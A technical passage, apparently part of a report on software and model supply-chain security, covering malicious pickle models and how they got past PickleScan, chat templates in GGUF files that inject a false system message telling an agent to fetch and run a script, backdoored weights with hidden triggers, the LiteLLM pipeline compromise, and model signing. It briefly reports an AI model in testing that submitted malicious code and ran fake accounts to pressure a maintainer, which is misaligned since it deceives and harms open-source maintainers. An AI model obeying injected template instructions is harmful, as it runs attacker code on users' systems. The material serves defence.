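In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that gave an attacker remote control of any machine that loaded them. Each file began with malicious instructions, followed soon after by an error. PickleScan checked that a file was valid before it looked for dangerous functions, so it reported the error and missed the malicious code. Python's interpreter doesn't check the whole file first, so it ran the malicious code before it reached the error.

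The files also used unusual compression, which probably helped them get past the hub's checks. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, two other scanners on the hub found no problem, and PickleScan apparently didn't recognise the file as a pickle. ReversingLabs thought the uploader was probably testing the method. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and changed PickleScan to examine broken files.

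JFrog reported three more flaws in PickleScan in June 2025, each with a severity score of 9.3. The maintainer fixed them in September, and JFrog published the details in December. One flaw arose because PickleScan used a file's extension to decide how to read it, while PyTorch checks the contents. Another arose because PickleScan stopped at a checksum error that PyTorch ignores. The third arose because PickleScan looked for exact names from its forbidden list, so it rated some functions from deeper inside a forbidden library as merely suspicious.

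Apart from that gap in the list, these failures happened because the scanner and the loader read the same file differently. A scanner that uses its own method to unpack files has to imitate every quirk of every loader. Qin and colleagues tried seven known examples of such differences, and none of the three older scanners could process any of them. DITTO avoids the problem by letting the real loader open the file and taking over just before the interpreter starts. The user still has to specify the loader if the file's extension is misleading.

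JFrog advises removing any model whose scan fails for any reason. This would have stopped files that exploited the extension and checksum flaws, since PickleScan gave an error for both. The advice wouldn't help when a scanner reads the whole file and misjudges it. Qin and colleagues made two malicious files that first change how Python looks up certain functions and then call one of them. ModelScan processed both files and found nothing wrong.

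### Safetensors and the pickle files that remain

The most reliable protection is a format that can't hold code. Hugging Face released safetensors for this purpose in 2022. A safetensors file starts with a header that gives each array's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest is numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory and never calls a function named in the file. Hugging Face says that Trail of Bits has audited the format.

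A safetensors file doesn't describe how the model calculates, so that has to come from an inference library or separate code. Someone also has to convert older models, and many publishers keep the pickle version next to the new one for compatibility. A program that loads the pickle version gets no benefit from the conversion.

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025, whereas Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% (929 of 10,023). Both studies defined popular as about 1,000 or more downloads a month, but Qin and colleagues counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. They also checked many of the files, while Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions, which can overcount. The figures therefore suggest that publishers of new models have largely moved away from pickle, but they don't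 show how much older pickle files are still used. Even among the new repositories, the most popular pickle file had 7.2 million downloads a month, and publishers of pickle files included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

### Loading pickle files more safely

PyTorch's restricted loading mode has a built-in list of allowed functions and refuses any others, so it doesn't rely on a separate scanner that might read the file differently. But in April 2025 OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) recorded a way for a model to run code even with the mode switched on. The flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and OSV gives it a severity score of 9.3. PyTorch's documentation had described the mode as safe, so the flaw put even careful users at risk. Version 2.6 fixed it and made the restricted mode the default.

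The restricted mode also blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle files and found that 219 (15.4%) contained a model the mode would reject. Some developers respond by turning the mode off for all their users. The flair library, for example, turns it off when loading its own language models, one of which has been downloaded more than a million times. Flair users may not know that the protection is off.

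The Keras framework has a similar problem with Lambda layers, which can hold any Python code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) cites them as evidence that the danger isn't limited to pickle. Keras's safe mode refuses to load these layers, but researchers have found ways around it, including CVE-2025-1550, which let a model run code through its configuration even in safe mode. Keras users therefore need both safe mode and a current version.

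PickleBall, Kellas and colleagues' system, makes a separate list of allowed functions for each library. It analyses the library's source code to work out which functions a legitimate model of that type needs, then enforces the list during loading. If a file names a function that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes a harmless placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use it. In the test, PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones, adding about 2.6% to the running time. PyTorch's restricted mode loaded 22% fewer harmless models.

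PickleBall isn't yet ready for general use. Kellas and colleagues had to edit some of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis worked. Qin and colleagues report that PickleBall rejected 36 of the 51 YOLO models. An attacker might still do harm by combining allowed functions in unexpected ways, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

A sandbox limits the damage if a model file runs malicious code. The user loads the model in an isolated container or virtual machine that has no network connection and holds no credentials. This works with every model, but it takes effort to set up, and a service that answers requests usually needs a network. A practical compromise is to load the pickle file in a sandbox once, save the weights as safetensors, and take only the new file out. Malicious code could still change the weights during the conversion, but the new file couldn't carry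 that code to the production server.

### Custom code in the model's repository

Safe weights don't protect users who run other code from the same repository. A new type of model may need Python code that Hugging Face's libraries don't include yet, so its configuration file can point the loader to files in the repository. The libraries run those files only if the user sets an option called `trust_remote_code`. Many model pages include instructions to set it, and few people read the code first.

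ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports an attack that JFrog discovered on 24 November. An AI agent had published what looked like a fine-tuned Llama model. The model's configuration pointed to code that stole credentials before the loader had read any weights. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's keys. About five hours later the same account, now renamed, uploaded another model, which contained no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face took down the attacker's 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of other victims.

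Attackers have also had ways to run code without the user's consent. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes flaws that the security company Zafran found in diffusers, a library for image-generating models with about seven million downloads a month. The library checked the configuration for custom code in one step and loaded the model in another. An attacker could change the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two steps. If thousands of people download a model, a brief change will catch some of them even though the gap is short. Another flaw needed no timing, because the loader looked for a file that the check ignored.

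The cause was similar to that of the PickleScan failures, since the library checked one thing and loaded another. On 1 May, Hugging Face released version 0.38.0, which fixed the flaws by moving the check to the point where the code loads. Users can also pin a model to one revision and read any custom code in that revision before running it.

### Chat templates and extra data in GGUF files

llama.cpp and the programs built on it use a format called GGUF, which puts the weights, tokenizer and chat template in one file. Like safetensors, it stores data and doesn't call Python functions, but the chat template is still a program.

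The template runs in a restricted engine, so it can't start programs itself, but it can add hidden instructions to the conversation. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on 26 November that found five malicious GGUF models. They had 2,428 downloads in total, though some people may have downloaded more than once.

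In one group of models, a certain phrase from the user made the template insert a false system message with instructions to download and run a script. This would work if the model was running as an agent with command-line access. In the other group, the attacker had hidden a Windows program in the file after the weights, where llama.cpp never reads. The attacker later changed the template so that the model began every answer with a command. A user who copied and ran the command would extract and start the hidden program.

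A GGUF loader ignores extra data at the end of a file, while the safetensors loader rejects any file that has it. Safetensors doesn't solve the template problem, because its models have the same kind of template in a separate file. Users can protect themselves by reading the template, which is usually short, and pinning the revision they have read. Anyone who had pinned the earlier version of the second group's models would have kept a template without the command. *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (Dobler, 2026) reported on 29 November that Hugging Face had blocked the five models.

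An attacker can also use a model file to exploit a bug in the program that reads it. llama.cpp is written in C++, which doesn't automatically stop a program from writing outside the memory it has reserved. If a file's header declares 1,073,741,824 entries of four bytes each, the total is 4,294,967,296 bytes, one more than the largest number that fits in 32 bits. A program that stores this total in 32 bits without checking that it fits gets zero, reserves almost no memory and then writes the entries over other data. Like the llama.cpp server flaw from January, this can let an attacker run code.

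Researchers have found similar errors in llama.cpp's GGUF reader, and the template parser has had flaws too, including the crash with a public exploit described earlier. A scanner that looks for suspicious functions won't detect a file that exploits the reader's errors, because the file contains only abnormal numbers. The remedy is to update the inference library and open unfamiliar files in a sandbox. The main safetensors loader is written in Rust, which prevents most of these memory errors.

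### Why most alarms are false

Malicious models are rare, so alarms are hard to interpret. Suppose people upload 1,000,000 models, of which 100 are malicious, and a scanner detects 99% of the malicious models but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It catches 99 malicious models and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, slightly less than 1%. For half the alarms to be real, the scanner would have to flag only about one harmless model in 10,000.

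A clean result looks far more reliable in this example, since only one of the 989,902 models that pass the scanner is malicious. But the calculation doesn't account for attackers who know how the scanner will respond. PickleScan is public, so an attacker can keep changing a file until it passes, then upload it. The detection rate for such files could be far below 99%.

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Nobody can examine that many warnings by hand, and a developer who has seen several false alarms is likely to ignore the next one.

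### What Hugging Face's labels mean

Hugging Face runs several scanners and shows their results next to each file. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the antivirus program ClamAV checks every file each time someone changes a repository. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has updated it to look for threats specific to AI models. PickleScan lists the imports in pickle files. Protect AI's scanner checks Keras files as well as pickle files. JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds, because code inside a model file is often harmless. Since October 2025, Hugging Face has also shown results from VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs.

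Qin and colleagues collected the pickle scan results for 10,125 files that might contain pickle, all from the recent popular repositories in their study.

| Result | Files | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | The scanner found only imports that it considers harmless |
| Caution | 2,998 | The scanner found an import that it doesn't recognise as safe |
| Unsafe | 21 | The scanner found an import that it considers dangerous |
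| No valid result | 1,266 | The file may not use pickle, or the scan may have failed |

Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found them all harmless. Most were YOLO models that used getattr. An "unsafe" label is still a reason to check why the model needs the import, because Hugging Face may already have removed the malicious files that other people found. "Caution" is too common to be much of a warning, since about a third of the files with a valid result had it.

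A missing label can mean that the scan is still running, hasn't started, or failed. Of the 1,266 files without a valid result, 685 used pickle. Qin and colleagues found nothing malicious in those 685, but a user who took the absence of a warning as approval would have had no valid scan result to rely on.

The labels also don't prevent downloads. Nguyen and colleagues describe a flagged text classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, which people had used as the base for 24 other models and in 82 applications on Hugging Face. Hugging Face lets users decide whether to download a flagged model, and as described earlier, the code that loads such models often doesn't check them. A company can enforce its own rule by having staff download models through an internal server that rejects pickle files and anything without a completed scan.

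### Behaviour trained into the weights

An attacker can also train a model to misbehave. A coding model might write secure programs until a prompt contains a certain phrase, and then add a weakness that the attacker knows how to use. The model could come as a valid safetensors file with an ordinary template and no custom code. Every scanner described here would pass it, because the same weights produce both the good and the bad behaviour. Kellas and colleagues exclude such backdoors from what PickleBall protects against, and a signature on the file would show only who published it.

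Users can test a model's answers, but they don't know which phrase is the trigger. If it is three words in a fixed order from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities. A tester who tried a million of them at random would have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

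## Controlling who can publish a release

Scanners can't find every harmful file, so users also rely on a project to control who publishes under its name. LiteLLM lost that control twice in 2026. In March, attackers bypassed its release pipeline with credentials stolen through the Trivy scanner, according to early evidence that LiteLLM (2026) published. In October, an attacker made the pipeline itself build and publish a malicious version.

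Between the two attacks, LiteLLM rebuilt the pipeline to include most of the controls described below. The October attack therefore tested those controls against an attacker who already had powerful access.

### Separate jobs for testing and publishing

A release pipeline runs a lot of code that the project's developers didn't write, including dependencies and scanners. As the Trivy attack showed, any of this code can steal secrets from the environment it runs in. Projects can limit this risk by testing in a job that has no secrets and publishing from a separate job that runs as little outside code as possible.

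Separate jobs can still affect each other if they share files. In December 2024, an attacker exploited an automated job at Ultralytics, the company behind the YOLO models. The job ran whenever someone proposed a change to the company's code on GitHub, and it inserted the name of that person's branch (a separate line of the code) into a command. The attacker proposed a change from a branch whose name contained another command, and the job ran it. The attacker apparently used this to put malicious files into a cache, where GitHub's build service keeps files for later jobs. The publishing job then built versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 with those files, and both versions mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. The source code on GitHub stayed clean. A publishing job is safer if it starts from a fresh copy of the source and ignores any cache that other jobs can change.

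A project can also keep its tests and its release job in separate repositories. An engineer who can edit the tests then doesn't automatically have permission to edit the release job, and neither does an attacker who takes over that engineer's account.

### Trusted Publishing

Many projects store a PyPI token in the pipeline, and a stolen copy works until someone revokes it. Trusted Publishing, which PyPI introduced in 2023, removes the need to store one. With GitHub it works like this:

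1. A maintainer tells PyPI which pipeline may publish the package, by naming the repository and the workflow file (the script that defines the job).
2. When the publishing job runs, it asks GitHub for an identity token. GitHub signs this token, which names the repository and workflow that the job belongs to.
3. The job sends the identity token to PyPI, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the names with those the maintainer registered.
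4. If they match, PyPI issues an upload token for that package. It expires after 15 minutes.

The pipeline stores no PyPI token, so an attacker who copies its stored secrets won't get one. But malware running inside the publishing job can request an upload token, so the method works properly only if tests and scans run outside that job.

The registration in step 1 can also name a GitHub environment, which is a set of conditions that a job must meet before it runs. Maintainers should use this option because, without it, PyPI accepts uploads from the named workflow file on any branch, so anyone who can create a branch can edit the file there and publish. With an environment, the maintainer can allow publishing from only one branch and require approval first.

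PyPI checks which pipeline sent a package but not what the pipeline put in it. Ultralytics was already using Trusted Publishing when its pipeline published the first two malicious versions. Within days the attacker published two more, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, this time with an ordinary PyPI token. According to PyPI's analysis of the attack, Ultralytics had never revoked the token, which was probably left over from before it adopted Trusted Publishing. Projects that switch to Trusted Publishing also need to delete their old tokens.

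### Accounts with limited rights

A program that uses a token from a person's login can usually do everything that person can do. If the person owns the GitHub organisation, the program can delete repositories, change security rules and add members, even if its only task is to fix typos. A service account avoids this because it belongs to one program and has only the rights that program needs.

An AI agent that writes code and proposes changes for review needs to read certain repositories, add branches to them and open pull requests. GitHub lets an organisation register such a program as an app, with tokens that cover only chosen repositories and expire after an hour. An app needs a separate permission to edit workflow files. If the organisation withholds that permission, someone who steals the agent's token can't easily add a job that copies the pipeline's secrets. The thief could still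 alter a script that an existing job runs, so the secrets need their own protection.

Giving an agent a token from a developer's own login is quicker than setting up an app with the right permissions, which makes it tempting in an experiment that may not last.

### Branch rules, approvals and fixed tags

GitHub blocks changes to a protected branch unless they meet conditions the project sets, such as approval by a reviewer. This prevents an attacker who has stolen one engineer's account from adding code directly to the main version. The same protection should cover the repository that holds the release job, because a small change there can redirect a release without altering the product's code.

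Many projects also require a second person to approve each release. GitHub can check only that two accounts took part, so a thief with two people's tokens can satisfy the rule alone. The risk depends on who may approve. Suppose ten engineers each have a 5% chance of having a token stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent. The chance that at least two of them have tokens stolen is 8.6%. If the rule instead requires one of the ten engineers and one particular approver, who also has a 5% risk, the chance that both required tokens are stolen is 2%. Real thefts often aren't independent, because one pipeline may hold several people's tokens.

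A hardware security key can reduce the risk that someone takes over an approver's account. The key is a small device that holds a private key that never leaves it. When the approver logs in, the website sends a random number, and the device signs it after the approver touches a button. A remote attacker who has only the password can't log in. But after login, the website gives the browser a session token that malware could copy, so an approval account is safest on a machine used for nothing else.

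Some registries and code hosts also let a project make its version tags immutable, so that nobody can move them as attackers did with Trivy's. This protects people who stay on an old version, but it doesn't protect against malicious code in a new one.

### What LiteLLM rebuilt after March

On 30 March, six days after the malicious uploads, LiteLLM released version 1.83.0 from a new pipeline. Dholakia, in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, lists the changes:

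- Security scans and unit tests run in isolated environments.
- Validation and release happen in different repositories.
- Releases to PyPI use Trusted Publishing, with no long-lived credentials.
- Docker release tags are immutable.
- LiteLLM signs its Docker images.

At first, the immutable tags did not cover GitHub's container registry, where LiteLLM keeps its official image. That work was still planned. LiteLLM also planned to publish provenance attestations, and it added OpenSSF's Scorecard and Allstar to its GitHub account. Allstar checks a project's security settings against a policy and can report when a branch has lost its protection.

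By October, LiteLLM also normally required an authorised engineer to start each release and a special account to approve it. LiteLLM had locked that account to a physical device in its office.

These changes dealt well with the weaknesses behind the March theft, but did less to limit what someone could do with an owner's GitHub account.

### How the October attack worked

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake on 27 May. A configuration file in one of the company's public repositories contained the master key to its copy of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents proposed code changes. Staff quickly noticed, overwrote the file and identified which exposed keys to revoke, but they never revoked the master key.

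Overwriting a file on GitHub doesn't make a secret safe again. Someone may have copied it in the meantime, and GitHub can keep showing the old version to people who know its hash. The master key still worked 136 days later.

On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the Agent Platform and took the GitHub token that the agents used to propose changes. LiteLLM hadn't created a service account for the agents. Their token came from the login of the owner of the company's GitHub organisation and had all of that person's rights. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before a sensitive change, but not when the change comes through a token of this kind, because the user passed the two-factor check when creating it. The attacker now had an owner's control over every repository.

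The attacker then added branches to internal repositories, with workflows that copied every secret available to the pipeline. Protection on the main branch doesn't prevent this, because GitHub can run a workflow from any branch. The secrets included GitHub tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainer rights. The attacker also got into several other internal systems and searched them mainly for keys to AI services.

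An outside investigation supports this part of the account. In *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, Zanki (2026) reported that the security company Socket had found secret-stealing workflows in LiteLLM's repository. They ran on 10 October, 11 days before the release, so the attacker apparently started copying secrets on the day the owner's token was stolen.

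Next the attacker tried to make the release repository fetch the package from a malicious source. They first submitted the change as an ordinary proposal, which would have looked harmless in the logs, but they couldn't get it approved because few people could approve changes to that repository. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change directly.

The attacker then needed only to get the release approved. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule to allow more frequent releases and backports, so any two engineers could start and approve a release without the device in the office. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. LiteLLM's pipeline published version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, or 4:40 a.m. in California. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers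 to target users* (Martin, 2026) describes the attacker as unidentified.

### Which controls could have stopped it

The full report on the attack shows that the owner's account could change the settings behind nearly all of LiteLLM's security controls. The controls were therefore separate but not independent, which makes it hard to accept LiteLLM's (2026) announcement, on the day of the attack, that the attacker had needed to defeat "multiple independent security controls". The company later warned that parts of that notice were inaccurate or incomplete.

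| Control | What defeated it in October | What would probably have held |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking exposed keys | Staff removed the file but left the master key valid | Revoking the key in May |
| Limited service account | LiteLLM had given its agents an owner's token | A token that could only propose changes in chosen repositories |
| Keeping secrets away from ordinary jobs | New workflows on internal branches could read engineers' tokens | Secrets that only jobs on a protected branch can read, with a different owner in charge of the rule |
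| Separate release repository | The owner's token covered that repository too | A separate organisation with a different owner account |
| Protected branch | The owner's token switched the protection off | The same separation, with an immediate alert when anyone changes the rule |
| Trusted Publishing | The attacker used the pipeline that PyPI trusted | A delay or a further approval at PyPI, outside GitHub |
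| Approval by a second person | Two stolen tokens counted as two people | An approver whose token is never stored in the pipeline |
| Hardware-bound approval | LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that week | Keeping the rule and enforcing it outside the owner's control |
| Immutable tags | The attacker published a new version | Nothing, since this control only protects existing versions |

The two easiest remedies are listed first. Revoking one key in May would have closed the route the attacker used. With a limited token, an attacker could still have got into the Agent Platform, but could not have disabled rules or read secrets across the company.

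The relaxed approval rule mattered less than the attention it has received suggests. Jensen and Wang point out that an attacker with the owner's token could have relaxed or removed the rule anyway. They think the attacker used separate identities to be less conspicuous in the audit log. If they are right, LiteLLM's decision to relax the rule made the attack harder to notice, but keeping the stricter rule wouldn't have prevented it.

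The restrictions on the release repository forced the attacker to abandon an inconspicuous proposal and disable a security rule. Disabling a security rule is rare enough in a release repository to justify waking someone up. The timing was also unusual, since LiteLLM normally published stable releases on Saturdays and 21 October was a Wednesday. However, staff who were expecting extra releases that week had less reason to be suspicious.

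Preventing the attack after 10 October would have required a control that the GitHub owner couldn't switch off. One option is a separate organisation for releases. It would need its own owner account, kept for emergencies, because a person who owns both organisations may have a token that works in both. Another option is the upload queue that Paterson proposed for package registries. If PyPI had held version 1.107.0 for several hours and notified the maintainers, people in California would have been awake before anyone could install it by default.

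The attack also shows a weakness in Trusted Publishing, which lets anyone who controls a project's GitHub repository publish its releases on PyPI. A project that keeps its PyPI token on a maintainer's laptop avoids this weakness, but the laptop can be infected. Most projects that automate their releases would otherwise store the token in GitHub, where October's attacker would have copied it along with the other secrets. For those projects, Trusted Publishing removes the stored token that an attacker could steal, without creating a new way to attack.

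### What LiteLLM has changed since

After the attack, LiteLLM removed every member account from its GitHub organisation except one that it was sure the attacker hadn't reached. It also began revoking all tokens for internal systems and outside services, including those the attacker probably never saw. Jensen and Wang call the incident "a strong illustration" of the danger of leaving an exposed key in place.

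In *What we are changing after October 21*, published on 30 October, LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version and that the hardening after March hadn't prevented this. The attack chain suggests why. LiteLLM had designed the new pipeline to stop untrusted code from stealing secrets, as it had in the earlier attack. The October attacker came in through an experimental system outside the release process and had the authority to change that process.

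LiteLLM also moved new stable versions and release candidates from Saturday to Tuesday morning in the week of 2 November, according to its *Release cadence changes and an LTS version pilot* (2026). A weekday release makes strict approval more practical, since people are more likely to be in the office with the approval device. LiteLLM began a one-month trial of a long-term support line, a version that receives fixes for longer than usual. In mid-November, it stopped signing its releases with a stored key.

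### Malicious code from contributors

All these controls assume that the people with legitimate access are honest. The best-known case where this was untrue is the attack on xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. Its only active maintainer, Lasse Collin, was unpaid. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes. In 2022 other accounts, which had little history and were probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and was soon publishing releases.

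Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of XZ Utils, released in early 2024, contained a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key run commands on some Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in March 2024 while investigating why logins were taking half a second longer than usual. By then only a few distributions had adopted the new versions, mostly in test editions.

The xz backdoor did not involve a stolen token, and two-factor login would not have prevented it. An automated release pipeline might have helped a little. The script that activated the backdoor was in the release archives that Jia Tan uploaded but not in the public source code. If a pipeline had built the archives from that code, Jia Tan would have had to add the script to the public source, where someone might have noticed it. However, the rest of the backdoor was in the public repository, disguised as test data,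 and nobody objected.

AI models can now attempt something similar. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. The xz campaign took more than two years of work, which limited how many projects one group could target this way. With a model that can write useful changes and run several accounts at once, such campaigns would take much less work.

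Maintainers can protect themselves by giving little weight to the number of accounts that support a change, since one attacker may control several accounts. They can also let a new co-maintainer review and merge code for a long time before granting the right to publish. Both are hard for an exhausted volunteer who has finally found help, which is why the xz attackers targeted one.

### The cost of strict controls

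Strict release controls take time, and LiteLLM publishes an unusual amount. In *August Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaffer report 79 security fixes, 375 other bug fixes and 142 feature changes in a single month. LiteLLM was backporting security fixes to the last four release lines. If all 79 had affected every line, its engineers would have had to make 316 changes.

LiteLLM's *Release cycle* describes a new stable version every week, with patch releases for urgent fixes. A week with one stable version and a patch for each of four older lines needs five approvals, which take less than an hour in total at ten minutes each. Waiting is a bigger problem, because someone has to be next to a particular device in a particular office. An engineer who finishes a fix on a Friday night has to wait until Monday or persuade a colleague to travel. People are most tempted to relax the rule in weeks with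 many urgent fixes, when an extra release is also least likely to look strange.

Waiting for approval is sometimes dangerous for users. A few hours' delay to LiteLLM's April fix would have done them very little harm, but attackers exploit some flaws much sooner. A project therefore needs an emergency procedure, preferably planned in advance.

The procedure can be as secure as the normal one. LiteLLM could have given a second hardware device to someone in another time zone, which would have sped up approvals without accepting ordinary tokens. A team that must relax a rule can set a date for the old rule to return automatically, and notify everyone when the change takes effect. It can also support fewer old versions so that fewer releases need approval.

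Most projects have far fewer people than LiteLLM, and many have only one maintainer, who can't provide a second approval. The best substitute is a delay. GitHub can make a publishing job wait for a set time, and if the maintainer gets a message when the wait begins, a day is usually long enough to notice an unplanned release. The maintainer can shorten the delay for an urgent security fix, but a thief with full control of the account could do the same.

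The other basic controls suit a project of any size. Trusted Publishing is free, takes a few minutes to set up on a supported build service, and then saves the work of replacing tokens. Removing personal tokens from automated systems takes an afternoon at most. A maintainer with little time should do these first, along with revoking any key that has ever appeared in public. In LiteLLM's case, these steps would have helped more than another approval step.

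Small teams can also rely on fewer outside publishers. On 11 May 2026 the security company Aikido discovered an attack that had put malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI. One of the PyPI packages was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the Python package for the AI company Mistral's service. The malware ran as soon as a program imported the package. LiteLLM also connects users to Mistral's models, but the attack didn't affect it because it sends web requests to Mistral directly and never installs the package. Writing those requests takes some extra work, but it leaves LiteLLM's developers with one fewer publisher to trust. Their own users have to trust LiteLLM, and *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* puts its downloads at more than 95 million a month, so the inconvenience of a locked device in an office is easy to justify.

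## Signing packages and models, and checking the signature

Users can't see a project's internal controls, so they can't tell when someone has switched one off. But they can check a release's signature on their own machines, where an intruder in the project's GitHub account can't disable the check. The check doesn't catch a malicious release that the project's own pipeline has signed, as happened at LiteLLM in October.

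### From a hash to a signature

A signing program computes a file's hash and then signs the hash. Suppose a publisher uses RSA, an older but still common method, with a public key of 33 and 3 and a private key of 7. If the file's hash is 4, the publisher raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.

A user who downloads the file computes its hash and gets 4. The user then raises the signature to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone had altered the file and its hash were now 5, the signature would still give 4 and the check would fail. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small, but a modern RSA key uses a number with more than 600 digits.

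A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed the file. The user still has to find out whose key it is, because an attacker can create a new key pair and use it to put a valid signature on a malicious file.

### How OMS signs a whole model

A model consists of several files, and signing each one separately leaves a gap. An attacker could combine this month's weights with last year's chat template, and every signature would still be valid. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) covers all the files with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, which works like this:

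1. The signing program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, which the publisher distributes with the model.

Signing a manifest of file hashes leaves the model's files unchanged, so the method works with any format. To verify the model, a user's program checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the hashes of the downloaded files, and compares them with those in the manifest.

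As an example, take a toy model whose three files contain one word each.

| File | Contents | SHA-256 hash begins |
|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | test | 9f86d081 |
| config.json | abc | ba7816bf |
| chat_template.jinja | hello | 2cf24dba |

An attacker changes the template to "Hello", which has a hash beginning 185f8db3. Which check fails depends on what else the attacker does.

| Attacker's action | File hashes | Signature on the manifest | Signer's identity |
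|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only the template | Template fails | Passes | Passes |
| Also puts the new hash in the manifest | Pass | Fails | Not established |
| Also signs the new manifest with another key | Pass | Passes | Fails |
| Gets the publisher's own pipeline to sign the new manifest | Pass | Passes | Passes |

The attacker could also delete the signature. This works against anyone who checks signatures only when they are present, so users need to reject unsigned models from publishers who normally sign. Or the attacker could add a file that the manifest doesn't list, such as a pickle version of the weights. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), suggests that model hubs reject such additions.

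A signature can reveal only changes made after signing. NVIDIA signs its models just before it publishes them, so its signature wouldn't reveal a change that an insider made between training and publication. CoSAI recommends signing at the end of training and again at publication. But a model can also be altered during training. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the OMS project, told OpenSSF in July 2026 about interns who had sabotaged other interns' training jobs by altering a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. The job then resumed from the altered copy. A signature on the finished model would still be valid, but checking a signature on each checkpoint before resuming could have caught the change.

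Signatures also don't carry over to converted models. Many llama.cpp users download a GGUF version made by someone other than the lab, often with the weights rounded to save memory. The conversion produces new files with new hashes, so the lab's signature doesn't cover them. Whoever converts the model can sign the new files and state which model they came from, but users then have to trust that person as well as the lab.

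### Stored keys, certificates and Sigstore

The simplest way to sign is with a stored key. The publisher keeps the private key and gives everyone the public one. If a thief copies the private key, the publisher has to replace it and tell every user to stop trusting the old one. LiteLLM had to replace the key for its container images on 23 October, two days after the malicious release. Users had to decide whether the new key was genuine just after an attacker had controlled the company's GitHub account. A week later LiteLLM added the new key's fingerprint, a short hash that identifies it, to its incident post.

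A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a named person or company. Users who trust the authority can accept any certificate it has signed, so they do not have to collect a key from every publisher. However, someone could still steal the publisher's private key.

Users also need to get the authority's certificate from somewhere safe. In NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, users download the model, the signature and the certificate from the company's service. An attacker who controlled that service could replace all three. Someone who had saved the certificate earlier would notice, so it is worth downloading once and keeping.

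Sigstore, a free signing service that OpenSSF oversees, removes the stored key. When a pipeline signs a file, the process works like this:

1. The signing program creates a temporary pair of keys and gets an identity token from the build service, as in Trusted Publishing.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links the temporary public key to that identity. The certificate expires after ten minutes.
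3. The program signs the file and records the signature in a public log. Anyone can read the log, and nobody can alter an old entry without leaving evidence.
4. The program deletes the private key.

People call this keyless signing, although it briefly uses a key. Most users check the signature long after the certificate has expired, so they rely on the recorded time, which shows that the program made the signature while the certificate was valid. They also have to specify the identity they expect. A person can sign in the same way with an e-mail account from a provider such as Google.

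Publishers can also watch the log for signatures made in their name. Maruseac recommends Sigstore because publishers no longer have to guard a key or deal with a leaked one. OMS still accepts stored keys and ordinary certificates because many organisations don't use Sigstore yet. Version 1.1, from about October 2025, added support for hardware security keys.

In the SolarWinds attack, the attackers altered the program during the build, and SolarWinds' normal process then signed it. CoSAI cites the attack as an example of the danger of leaked signing keys, but it isn't a good one. Short-lived keys would not have prevented it or the October attack on LiteLLM.

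### Provenance attestations and the SLSA levels

An OMS signature covers the contents of the files. A provenance attestation also records which source and process produced them. CoSAI describes a third kind of signed claim, about a property of the model, such as its score on a test. The signature shows who made the claim but doesn't prove that it is true. If the claim is false, users can stop trusting the signer.

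SLSA, the framework behind the earlier map of entry points, grades the build process in three levels.

| Level | What it requires | What it adds for the user |
|---|---|---|
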